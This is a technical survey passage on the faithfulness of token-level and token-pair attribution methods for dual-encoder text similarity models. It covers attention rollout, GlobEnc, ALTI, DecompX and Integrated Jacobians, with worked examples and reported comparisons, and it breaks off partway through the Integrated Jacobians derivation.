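# Faithfulness of token-level attributions in dual-encoder text models

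## What a dual encoder computes and what a faithful attribution must show

A dual encoder turns two texts into vectors separately and scores the pair by comparing the vectors. Search engines use dual encoders to rank documents against a query, and other programs use them to group similar texts or find passages for a chatbot to draw on. Document vectors do not depend on the query, so an operator can compute them once and store them. Dual encoders are also called bi-encoders, or Siamese encoders when the two sides share weights.

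The score is a single number that doesn't show which words produced it. A token-level attribution divides that number among the tokens (the words or pieces of words that the encoder reads as input) of the two texts. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for wanting an attribution: to learn why a search returned one document and omitted another, or whether a high score came from shared meaning or just from shared words. An attribution can answer such questions only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used to compute the score.

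### From two sentences to one number

A dual encoder processes the sentences "The coffee was not good" and "Bad coffee" through the same steps but in separate passes, so neither sentence affects the vectors computed for the other. A tokenizer splits the first sentence into five tokens (a rarer word would be split into several) and usually adds a marker at the start and another at the end. The encoder looks up a vector of several hundred numbers for each token, and a stack of transformer layers then updates these vectors. The smaller version of BERT, the 2018 language model on which many dual encoders build, has twelve such layers. In every layer, attention lets each position take in information from the others, so by the last layer the vector at the position of "good" should contain some information about "not".

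Each sentence is now a table of vectors with one row per position. Pooling reduces the table to a single vector of fixed length, the embedding. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which made this design popular for sentences, tried three kinds of pooling: averaging all the rows (the default), keeping only the first row, and keeping the largest value in each column. In BERT, the first row belongs to a special marker that can serve as a summary of the text. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, lacks that marker, and *DefSent* (2021) gives RoBERTa's sentence-opening marker as the substitute. Models that read strictly from left to right have processed the whole text only at the last position, so that position is the natural choice. RepSim, a reference method in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), compares texts by the final-layer vector at that position.

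The choice of pooling method has large effects. Reimers and Gurevych took BERT without further training and correlated its similarity scores with human ratings on seven datasets. The mean rank correlation was about 0.55 when they averaged the token vectors and 0.29 when they used only the vector at the first position.

The last step compares the two embeddings. Write $a$ and $b$ for the texts, $g$ and $h$ for the two encoders with their pooling included (in a Siamese model they are the same function), and $k$ for an entry of the embedding. The dot product is

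$$s = \sum_k g_k(a)\,h_k(b).$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product after each embedding is divided by its length, so it compares only their directions. If we treat this division as the final step of $g$ and $h$, everything below also holds for cosine. Because of the division, a word that pushes $g(a)$ at right angles to $h(b)$ can lower the cosine by making $g(a)$ longer before it is divided, even though the word adds nothing to the undivided dot product.

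A cross-encoder takes the two texts as one joined input, so its attention can compare them word by word from the first layer. This often gives better scores but is much slower. Reimers and Gurevych report that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 65 hours with a BERT cross-encoder and about 5 seconds with their dual encoder.

### Scores for tokens and scores for pairs

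The simplest attribution gives one number to each token. A pair attribution gives one number to each pair of tokens, one from each text. These numbers form a matrix whose rows are the tokens of the first text and whose columns are the tokens of the second. For the coffee sentences, the matrix has five rows and two columns without the markers.

The extra dimension is there because every term in the formula for $s$ is the product of one factor from $a$ and one from $b$. If $h_k(b)$ is zero, entry $k$ adds nothing to the score, whatever the value of $g_k(a)$. If $h_k(b)$ is negative, a large positive $g_k(a)$ lowers the score. The contribution of "coffee" in the first sentence therefore depends on the second sentence, and a different second sentence could shrink it or flip its sign.

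It helps to work through an encoder simple enough to split exactly. Suppose each token $i$ of the first text adds a fixed vector $p_i$ to the embedding regardless of its neighbours, and each token $j$ of the second text adds $q_j$. Then

$$s = \Big(\sum_i p_i\Big)^{\top}\Big(\sum_j q_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} p_i^{\top} q_j,$$

and the attribution to the pair $(i,j)$ is just $p_i^{\top} q_j$. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from the same decomposition, written for general input features. A real encoder has no such fixed $p_i$, because the layers mix the tokens before pooling. The attribution methods differ mainly in what they put in its place.

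Single-token scores are what remains after adding up a row or a column of the matrix, and the addition loses the matching. Here is an invented case in which two encoders compare a text containing "doctor" and "car" with a text containing "physician" and "vehicle":

| Token pair | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| doctor, physician | 0.4 | 0 |
| doctor, vehicle | 0 | 0.4 |
| car, physician | 0 | 0.4 |
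| car, vehicle | 0.4 | 0 |

Both encoders give the pair of texts a score of 0.8, and each of the four words receives 0.4 under either encoder. Encoder A matches synonyms and encoder B matches nonsense, but no list of single-token scores could distinguish them. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same loss of information with captions and photographs. A single-input method can spread the overall similarity over the caption or over the image, but it cannot link a phrase to the image region that the model matched with it.

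With the second text held fixed, $s$ is an ordinary function of the first, so it is legitimate to ask how much each token in the first text mattered to $s$. This question is narrower than asking how the two texts match. Opitz and colleagues' conclusion that single-token methods "do not suffice" for similarity models is therefore right about matching but a little too strong otherwise.

Pair matrices separate effects across the two texts but don't separate effects within one text. In the coffee example, "not" and "good" jointly produce the sense that matches "bad", so the effect involves three words and the matrix must split it between two cells. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, show such a matrix for a sentence pair with a score of 0.82, in which "not ... good" aligns with "bad" and "coffee" with "coffee". Its cells refer to vectors at the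 model's ninth layer, which already contain much information from other tokens.

Average pooling makes a shortcut tempting. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the final-layer vectors at the positions of two texts with $n$ and $m$ tokens, the dot product of the averages is

$$s = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} u_i^{\top} v_j,$$

which splits the score exactly into pairs of positions without any attribution method. But a position in the last layer is no longer the word that stood there at the input, and Opitz and colleagues warn against reading an alignment of the one as an alignment of the other. First-position pooling exposes the trick: the same arithmetic then assigns the entire score to the pair of opening markers.

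Few methods attribute the score to pairs of tokens. *Xetrieval* (2026), a paper on explaining dense retrieval, cites two lines of work: the integrated Jacobians of Möller's group, which average each encoder's derivatives along a path, and BiLRP, which propagates the score backwards through the layers. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) extended BiLRP to text encoders in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*.

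### Faithful is one thing, plausible another

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, crediting earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. This field now relies on that distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

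An attribution can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model works.

Comparing a similarity model's attributions with human judgments of which words correspond in two sentences cannot establish that the attributions are faithful, because it tests the model and the attribution at once. Opitz and colleagues point to a dataset by Lopez-Gazpio and colleagues (2017) that could be used for this comparison, in which segments of sentence pairs carry labels for how they relate. If an attribution disagrees with the annotators, either it is wrong about the model, or it is right about a model that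 matches the wrong words. Agreement is also inconclusive, because a program that ignored the model and highlighted synonyms from a thesaurus would score well on any encoder, even one that had learned nothing.

A person comparing "The coffee was good" with "The coffee was not good" would mark "not" as the word that matters. Opitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Weller and colleagues (2024) in which search models had to rank documents that differed only by a negation, and most did no better than chance. If a model ignores "not", a faithful attribution gives the word a score near zero, and a human grader would mark the attribution down for that.

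Vasileiou and Eberle found a milder version of this problem in an encoder they had trained to count the nouns two sentences share. Comparing the token vectors directly matched identical words of every kind. This was wrong for that encoder because only the nouns counted, though most readers would accept the result.

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement for a more general reason: anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out human gold labels, because a method has to explain a model's errors as well as its successes. Human highlights are still useful once faithfulness has been established by other means, because differences between the attribution and the highlights then reflect the model's behaviour.

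The same paper argues that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will diverge from the model on some inputs, which a determined critic will find. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. They left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

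### What one can ask of an attribution

Work on dual encoders has measured faithfulness in three ways. The first is to check completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the score, or to its difference from the score at some reference input. The second is to check whether the attributions predict what happens when words change, which deletion tests do by removing tokens in order of attribution. The third is to check whether the attributions recover a known mechanism in a model whose builders put the rule there, as with the noun counter.

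Möller and colleagues base their claim of faithfulness on the attribution matrix adding up exactly to the prediction, which they say makes the attributions "provably correct". This property, completeness, is a weak guarantee on its own. Dividing any score by the number of cells and writing the result in every cell also produces a matrix that adds up exactly, for every model and every pair of texts, but that matrix contains no information about which words matched. Completeness therefore supports a claim of faithfulness only in combination with how the method computes the values.

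More plausible methods than the even split can also agree on the total score but disagree about how the model produced it. Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to count matching digits in two sequences of six, so that the right answer was known for every pair. They compared BiLRP with a simpler method, Hessian × Product, which multiplies each pair of input values by the score's second derivative with respect to that pair. For networks of rectifier units without bias terms, both methods' attributions provably add up to the score. Hessian × Product still gave some pairs spurious negative values, and BiLRP came closer to the true matches.

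An attribution can also predict the effects of deletions correctly but misrepresent how the model produced the match. Suppose an encoder uses maximum pooling and a text mentions coffee twice, with each mention producing the same top value in the embedding entry that registers coffee. Deleting either mention leaves the embedding unchanged, so an attribution that perfectly predicts the effects of single deletions would give both mentions zero, even though the match depends entirely on that word.

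*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines the conflict between summing and predicting in attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods for single inputs, are both complete and linear. The paper proves that for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only such attributions cannot in general do better than guessing whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, because very different models can share the same attribution.

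Suppose a model has one feature, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. For an input of 1 and a reference of 0, a complete attribution method must credit the feature with the full rise of 1, even though a small change to the feature at that input doesn't change the output.

The theorem concerns attributions to the features of one input and describes the worst case over all models in a class, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. It does not prove that any given pair matrix misleads, but it does mean that we cannot infer what the encoder would do with a different word just because the matrix sums correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating exactly which question one wants answered and, if it is about changed inputs, querying the model directly many times. For example,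 to find out whether "terrible coffee" would score as high as "bad coffee", one can run the encoder on both.

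## Tracing a word through attention, skip connections and normalisation

A real encoder has no fixed vector $p_i$ for each token, but we can still write the final embedding of a particular text as a sum of one vector per input token. The procedure starts from the input, where each position holds only its own token, and rewrites every step of every layer to take such a sum as input and produce another as output. Most steps can be rewritten exactly if we freeze a few quantities at the values they took for that text. The older, less compute-intensive methods leave out some of the steps or replace the vectors with single numbers, so their results can differ widely.

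### One encoder layer in order

In BERT and similar models, a layer consists of attention, a skip connection, layer normalisation, a feed-forward block, a second skip connection and a second normalisation. Let $x_i$ be the layer's input vector at position $i$, and suppose we have already decomposed it into a sum $x_i = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}$, where $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ is the part that came from input token $k$. At the first layer, this sum has a single term, from token $i$ itself.

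Attention mixes the positions. Each attention head $h$ gives every position $j$ a weight $\alpha^h_{ij}$, with the weights for a given $i$ adding up to one, and sums the vectors $x_j$ with these weights after multiplying them by a matrix $W^h$ (the value map). Setting aside a constant bias vector, the output is

$$z_i = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h = \sum_k \Big( \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, x_{j\leftarrow k} W^h \Big).$$

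The second form only regroups the terms by input token, so the bracket is token $k$'s part of $z_i$. This is exact, but it treats the attention weights as fixed. The model computes those weights from the same vectors, by comparing a "query" at position $i$ with a "key" at position $j$, so a token can also affect $z_i$ by changing the weights. A token that shifts attention from one neighbour to another but contributes little of its own vector gets almost no credit.

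The skip connection then adds $x_i$ to $z_i$. Token $k$'s part becomes $x_{i\leftarrow k} + z_{i\leftarrow k}$, which is exact with nothing frozen.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant $\beta$. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but standard deviations do not add. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, therefore divide every part by the standard deviation $s(y)$ of the whole vector $y$:

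$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_k \frac{y_k - m(y_k)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $m$ is the mean and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The parts add up exactly, although $s(y)$ itself depends on all the tokens.

The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The matrices preserve sums but the activation function does not, so this step requires an approximation. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) replaces the function $f$ at each entry with a straight line through the origin and the point the model reached. For an entry $u$, the line has slope $f(u)/u$, and the method multiplies each token's part of $u$ by that slope. The parts still add up to the true output, but the way they divide it among tokens is a convention. Suppose a unit outputs its input when positive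 and zero otherwise, and "good" contributes +1 to that input while "not" contributes −3. The total is −2, so the output and the slope are both 0 and both words receive nothing, although without "not" the unit would have output 1.

The second skip connection and the second normalisation work like the first. The biases are constant vectors that several steps add, and they come from no token. One can drop them, but then the parts no longer add up to the state. One can also keep them as a separate term or divide them among the tokens. Modarressi and colleagues divide each bias in proportion to the absolute value of its dot product with each token's part.

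Pooling is easy to handle. If the model averages over positions, the result is still a sum of parts, because the vector at each position is one. If it keeps only the first position, we keep the parts of that position's vector. For cosine similarity, we hold the embedding's length fixed, as we did with the standard deviation in normalisation.

### Two tokens and one skip connection

Suppose that the first position reads two tokens, $x_1 = (1,0)$ and $x_2 = (0,1)$, with attention 0.5 on each, and that the value map shrinks every vector to a tenth of its length. Attention produces $0.05\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2$. The skip connection adds $x_1$, and the result is

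$$1.05\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2 = (1.05,\ 0.05).$$

How much of this came from each token depends on how one reads the layer:

| Basis of the shares | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 50% | 50% |
| Attention rollout, which gives the skip path a fixed half | 75% | 25% |
| Actual coefficients | 95% | 5% |

Suppose the other text has the embedding $(1,-1)$. Its dot product with $(1.05, 0.05)$ is 1. Token 1 contributes +1.05 and token 2 contributes −0.05, so the second token lowers the score. We can see this only by comparing the parts with the other embedding. None of the three rows could have shown it, and neither could the lengths of the two parts, 1.05 and 0.05, because a length is never negative.

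We can add normalisation to the example with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The output $(1.05, 0.05)$ has mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.5, so it becomes $(1,-1)$. Token 1's part becomes $(1.05,-1.05)$ and token 2's part becomes $(-0.05, 0.05)$. These parts sum to the normalised output, and they contribute +2.1 and −0.1 to the score of 2 with the other embedding.

Deleting token 2 would leave the score at 2, although these numbers might suggest that it would rise to 2.1. All the attention would fall on token 1, giving the output $(1.1, 0)$, which normalisation again turns into $(1,-1)$. The score stays the same because the standard deviation, which we froze, changes with the text. Two-entry vectors exaggerate the effect, since normalisation lets them vary very little, but the cause is the same in vectors of realistic size.

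Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found that contribution and effect can also differ in trained models that generate text. They too froze the attention weights and activations, which turns the whole network into a linear graph, and traced credit backwards through it. Unlike DecompX, their procedure also sends credit through the queries and keys. It gives a third each to query, key and value, which is another convention. On prompts where GPT-2 small has to work out which of two named people received a drink, parts of the first layer received high credit. On control prompts without the task, those parts received just as much credit, while credit fell sharply for components that earlier experiments had shown to matter. So the first layer contributed to the output, but it behaved like a constant and had little to do with solving the task.

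### Rollout and the size of the skip path

Attention rollout is the oldest of these methods and uses only attention weights. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) average each layer's weights over its heads to get a matrix $A$. They account for the skip connection by forming $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, then multiply the matrices from all layers. Each entry of the product sums over all paths from an input token to an output position, with each path weighted by the product of the matrix entries along it. Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from token to output.

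"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" mainly tests rollout and flow on a six-layer encoder trained to decide whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, given a beginning such as "the key to the cabinets". The test replaces one token at a time with a placeholder and records the change in the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70. The improvement was much less clear in DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, trained to classify film reviews. None of the three scores had a correlation above 0.14 with input gradients, which were the comparison used for that model.

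Kobayashi and colleagues checked the assumption about sizes behind the fixed half. Their norm-based analysis follows the actual vectors through attention, the skip connection and the first normalisation, and measures each part's contribution by its length. They then compute a context-mixing ratio by dividing the length of the summed vector from other positions by that length plus the length of the vector from the position itself. In the two-token example, the ratio before normalisation is $0.05/1.10$, or about 5%.

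For BERT-base reading Wikipedia text, the average mixing ratio was 97% when calculated from attention weights alone and 49% with rollout, which gives the skip connection a fixed weight of one half. The actual vectors gave 22% with the skip connection included and 19% with normalisation included as well. For RoBERTa-base the ratio was 16%. Roughly four fifths of an attention block's output therefore comes from the position's own previous state, mostly through the skip connection but also through the position's attention to itself. The ratio for single positions in BERT-base ranged from 1% to 61%.

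Kobayashi and colleagues trace the low ratio to two properties of attention. The value map tends to shorten vectors (to 0.88 of their length on average in BERT-base, by an estimate that assumes random inputs), and the heads put much of their weight on tokens whose transformed vectors are short. Normalisation lowers the ratio a little further, because its learned scaling gives more weight to what came through the skip connection. The ratio also depends on model size. It was 37% in the smallest BERT, whose value maps lengthen vectors, and 15% in BERT-large.

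They also found that frequent words in BERT-base take in more context than rare ones, so the position of "the" holds relatively more information from its neighbours. In a text embedding, this could work like the old practice of giving common words less weight. The pattern was stronger in BERT-large but absent or reversed in the smaller models.

A small amount of mixing in each layer adds up. If we multiply the average shares over BERT-base's twelve layers, as rollout would, about 8% of the final state comes through the path that stays at its own position. Assuming a fixed half at every layer gives 0.03%. These figures are rough because vector lengths do not combine like proportions and the calculation omits the feed-forward blocks, but they show how an error in the assumed share for each layer compounds across layers. They also show how a last-layer vector can contain much besides its own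 word even when the skip path is strong.

### The rest of the layer: GlobEnc and ALTI

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended the norm-based analysis to the second skip connection and the second normalisation, and then multiplied the layers together as in rollout, with the measured lengths in place of attention weights and no fixed half. GlobEnc leaves out the feed-forward block, except that the block's output affects the standard deviation in the second normalisation. They added the components one by one and measured how well the scores agreed with gradient-based saliency, which multiplies each token's input vector by the derivative of the class score. These are the rank correlations for BERT classifiers of sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain):

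| What the rolled-out score includes | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, fixed half for the skip path | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Vector lengths, fixed half for the skip path | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual skip path | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

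The fifth row is the analysis of Kobayashi and colleagues extended over all layers. It decomposes the attention block exactly but agrees with saliency no better than raw attention does. Evidently, adding a correct step to an incomplete account can make the account worse. A weakness of the table is that it measures agreement with saliency, which is itself an attribution method. Two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model, so the high figure for GlobEnc is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

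*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) proposes ALTI, which scores each token's contribution vector by its distance from the complete output of the attention block instead of by its length. A contribution close to the output counts as important. Suppose three tokens contribute $(10,0)$, $(-10,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the output is $(0,1)$. By length, the first two tokens dominate, although they cancel exactly. By ALTI's distance, the sum of absolute differences, the third token is 0 away from the output and the other two are 11 away, so the third gets the credit. ALTI then combines the layers by rollout, and it also leaves out the feed-forward block.

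Another way to cover the whole layer is to intervene in it. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) set one token's value vector to zero and measure how much the layer's outputs change, which includes the effect of the feed-forward block without a linear approximation. They reported that this score, Value Zeroing, did better than the alternatives within a layer and in tests of faithfulness. The DecompX paper disputes the result for whole models, as Value Zeroing did poorly in that paper's masking tests. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the poor performance mainly to an evaluation that removed one token at a time. Removing either adjective alone from "The movie was great and amusing" may leave the sentiment intact, so single removals make both look unimportant. They add that a difference in set-up may also have contributed.

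### DecompX and the comparisons on classifiers

GlobEnc and ALTI reduce vectors to numbers at every layer before multiplying the layers together, which loses each vector's direction. If a token has contributed $v$ to one position and $-v$ to another after one layer, and the next layer averages the two positions, the token's contribution becomes zero. Rollout still assigns it a substantial contribution because it works with sizes, which are all positive.

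DecompX carries the vectors $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ through every step described above, including the feed-forward block, and then through the classification head, the small network that turns the final vector into class scores. It converts them to numbers only at the end, and these numbers are signed and add up to the score of the chosen class.

Modarressi and colleagues tested it on BERT-base classifiers by masking tokens in order of attributed importance and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the average fall over all masking levels, so higher is better. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

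| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward blocks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

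DecompX outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on all four tasks. Keeping only the top-ranked 10% of tokens lowered SST-2 accuracy by 2.6 points with DecompX, 7.3 with the next best vector method and 15.6 with the best gradient method.

In the last row, DecompX runs without the classification head and has to use vector lengths, and on SST-2 and HateXplain it then does worse than ALTI. Much of its lead on those datasets therefore seems to come from the head, which shows which direction in the final vector counts towards the predicted class. The rival methods lacked this information. GlobEnc and ALTI don't use the head, and for the gradient methods Modarressi and colleagues used the length of each token's gradient vector, which removes the sign. An unsigned score can rank a word that counts against the prediction near the top, and masking that word makes the prediction more confident.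 Signed gradient scores would have been harder to beat. Modarressi and colleagues did run one equal comparison, in which both methods used vector lengths at the end and neither used the head, and carrying whole vectors still beat rollout.

Sharing out the biases made almost no difference, and the version without them did slightly better on three of the four tasks. That version's attributions do not add up to the model's output, so giving up completeness did not worsen the deletion test results here. Modarressi and colleagues say they include biases to put the zero point in the right place, so that a reader can tell support from opposition.

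These comparisons date from 2022 and 2023 and concern small English classifiers, but later work sometimes treats them as a general guarantee. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) shortens prompts for large language models by dropping words that receive low GlobEnc or DecompX scores in a 110-million-parameter BERT. Its bound on the resulting loss assumes that a token's score limits the harm of deleting it, and it cites the GlobEnc and DecompX papers as support. The masking tests average over many deletions, so they do not establish this assumption for single words. The scores also describe BERT, while the shortened prompts go to a different model.

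### From one vector per token to a matrix of pairs

The equivalent of a classification head in a dual encoder is the embedding of the other text. It supplies the direction against which to measure each token's part, and since it is itself a sum of parts, the result is a pair attribution. Write $g_{\leftarrow i}$ for the part of the first embedding that came from token $i$, and $h_{\leftarrow j}$ for the part of the second that came from token $j$. With the biases shared out,

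$$s = \Big(\sum_i g_{\leftarrow i}\Big)^{\top}\Big(\sum_j h_{\leftarrow j}\Big) = \sum_{i,j} g_{\leftarrow i}^{\top}\, h_{\leftarrow j}.$$

This is the same split as for the simple encoder, except that each part now depends on the text around the token. The comparison step adds no further approximation.

In the two-token example before normalisation, the first text has the parts $(1.05,0)$ and $(0,0.05)$. Suppose the other embedding, $(1,-1)$, comes from two tokens with the parts $(1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Then the pair of first tokens contributes +1.05, the pair of second tokens contributes −0.05, and the two mixed pairs contribute nothing.

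Unlike multiplying last-layer vectors position by position, this method also works for encoders that keep only the first position's final vector. DecompX splits that vector, which belongs to the opening marker, into contributions from each input word. An operator can decompose a document once, store one vector per token, and produce the matrix for any later query with a single matrix multiplication.

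Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, applied this to dense retrievers, the dual encoders that search engines use to find documents. They looked at 60 cases in which a retriever had ranked the wrong document first and drew the matrices as heat maps. In one map, "esteban gomez" in the query failed to match "estevao gomes" in the document, although the names belong to the same person. They used the maps to guess what the retrievers favoured, then tested those guesses on pairs of documents they wrote to differ in one respect. This was sensible, because the masking tests on classifiers give little evidence about whether a heat map of word pairs is faithful for a retriever, and a map can suggest a good experiment even if some of its cells are wrong.

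Biases need more care here than in a classifier. If the two encoders share weights and the score is an unnormalised dot product, both embeddings contain the constant $\beta$ from the last normalisation, so every score includes $\beta^{\top}\beta$ regardless of the texts. DecompX spreads this constant term over the word pairs, where it looks like evidence of a match. For explaining why one document outranked another, it is better to give the biases their own row and column, so that the entries still add up to the score.

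Other methods of tracing contributions treat the skip connection differently. BiLRP, for example, needs a rule for dividing relevance between the skip path and the block it bypasses.

### When the number of paths decides the score

Rollout adds up every route by which information could travel from a token to the output. This is harmless only if all tokens have about the same number of routes. In left-to-right models they don't, because a causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their scores would be biased towards early tokens in such models, and suggested correcting for the number of positions that can attend to each token.

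Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, worked out how strong the lean is. A route through $L$ layers from position $s$ to a later position $t$ may stay in place or move forward at each layer, so the number of routes is

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}.$$

With 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the token just before the end and about $3\times10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. If every step had the same weight, rollout would rank the tokens from earliest to latest, regardless of their content. Real weights are unequal, so Jin and colleagues tested how much of the problem remains. They gave four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families questions whose answers were in the prompt, replaced chosen words with random ones and recorded how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. These changes were almost unrelated to the words' positions.

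Both path-summing scores, rollout and attention flow, followed token position. Rollout favoured early tokens on every test set, and its rank correlation with closeness to the end of the prompt lay between −0.91 and −0.54. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ordered the words exactly from first to last in 383 of 384 prompts. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, neither score, nor simple distance, correlated above 0.37 with the measured changes. Jin and colleagues' own score, which uses only the single strongest route from each token, reached 0.67 and 0.68 with the two models tested on those paragraphs. For words that held the answer, this route almost always stayed on the skip path, jumped once to the final position and stayed there.

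Rollout may fail partly because it gives the skip path a fixed weight of one half, which the experiment kept. If attention contributes much less than half of each state in these models too, routes with many jumps should count for far less than rollout assumes. However, better weights may not fully fix the problem. Effective resistance, another score that adds up parallel routes, followed position almost perfectly even when Jin and colleagues took its weights from the model's derivatives.

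They did not test any embedding model, and the counting argument fails for encoders like BERT. Without a causal mask, a route may pass through any position at each of the $L-1$ intermediate layers, so in a text of $n$ tokens there are $n^{L-1}$ routes from each token, early or late, to each output position. Rollout therefore avoids this fault in such an encoder, though it still has its others.

Embedding models built from left-to-right language models are more exposed, particularly when they use the vector at the last position as the embedding of the text. The whole text then feeds into a final position, as in the structure Jin and colleagues describe. The skip path adds a complication because it carries the last token, often just an end marker, into that embedding. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) matched the internal vectors of Gemma-2-2B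 to the nearest words in its vocabulary. They found that the vector at each position resembled its own input token until about layer 17 of 26, then came to resemble the next word. Gemma-2-2B is also a text generator, and training it to produce embeddings could move or remove that transition.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) claims only that rollout describes how attention spreads, not how the hidden states evolve. DecompX also sums over paths, but it sums vectors, so contributions that arrive by different routes can cancel. A replacement test like Jin and colleagues' could settle whether enough of them cancel to remove the preference for early tokens in a left-to-right embedding model. The test would measure the change in similarity score instead of the change in the answer.

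## Integrated Jacobians and the limits of adding up to the score

Integrated Jacobians, which Möller and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid most of the freezing that DecompX relies on. The method starts from a reference input meant to carry no information and moves in small steps to the actual words of each text, measuring at every step how sensitive the embedding is to each token. It produces a matrix of values for token pairs, and these values add up to the score or to a known combination of scores.

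### Deriving the matrix

The starting point is integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017 for models with one input. Take a model that turns an input vector $x$ into a number $F(x)$, let $r$ be the reference, and walk from $r$ to $x$ in a straight line. On each short stretch of the walk, every input entry changes the output by its derivative times the distance it moves. Adding up these changes for entry $i$ over the whole walk gives its attribution:

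$$\phi_i = (x_i-r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(r+\alpha(x-r)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The positive and negative attributions add up to $F(x)-F(r)$, which depends only on the values of $F$ at the endpoints $x$ and $r$.

A dual encoder needs two references, $r_a$ and $r_b$. Möller and colleagues use rows of padding tokens (the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length), each as long as its text. Writing $f(a,b)$ for the score, they start from

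$$\Delta = f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b).$$

The two subtractions remove whatever score each text gets against mere padding, and the last term corrects for what they both removed. A difference between two values of a function is the integral of its derivative, and applying this once for each text gives a double integral:

$$\Delta = \int_{r_b}^{b}\int_{r_a}^{a}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j.$$

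The next step works only for dual encoders. The score is $\sum_k g_k(x)\,h_k(y)$, where $g$ does not depend on $y$ and $h$ does not depend on $x$, so the integral separates:

$$\Delta = \sum_k\Big(\int_{r_a}^{a}\sum_i\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i\Big)\Big(\int_{r_b}^{b}\sum_j\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial y_j}\,dy_j\Big).$$

In a cross-encoder each text affects how the model processes the other, and the two integrals would stay entangled.

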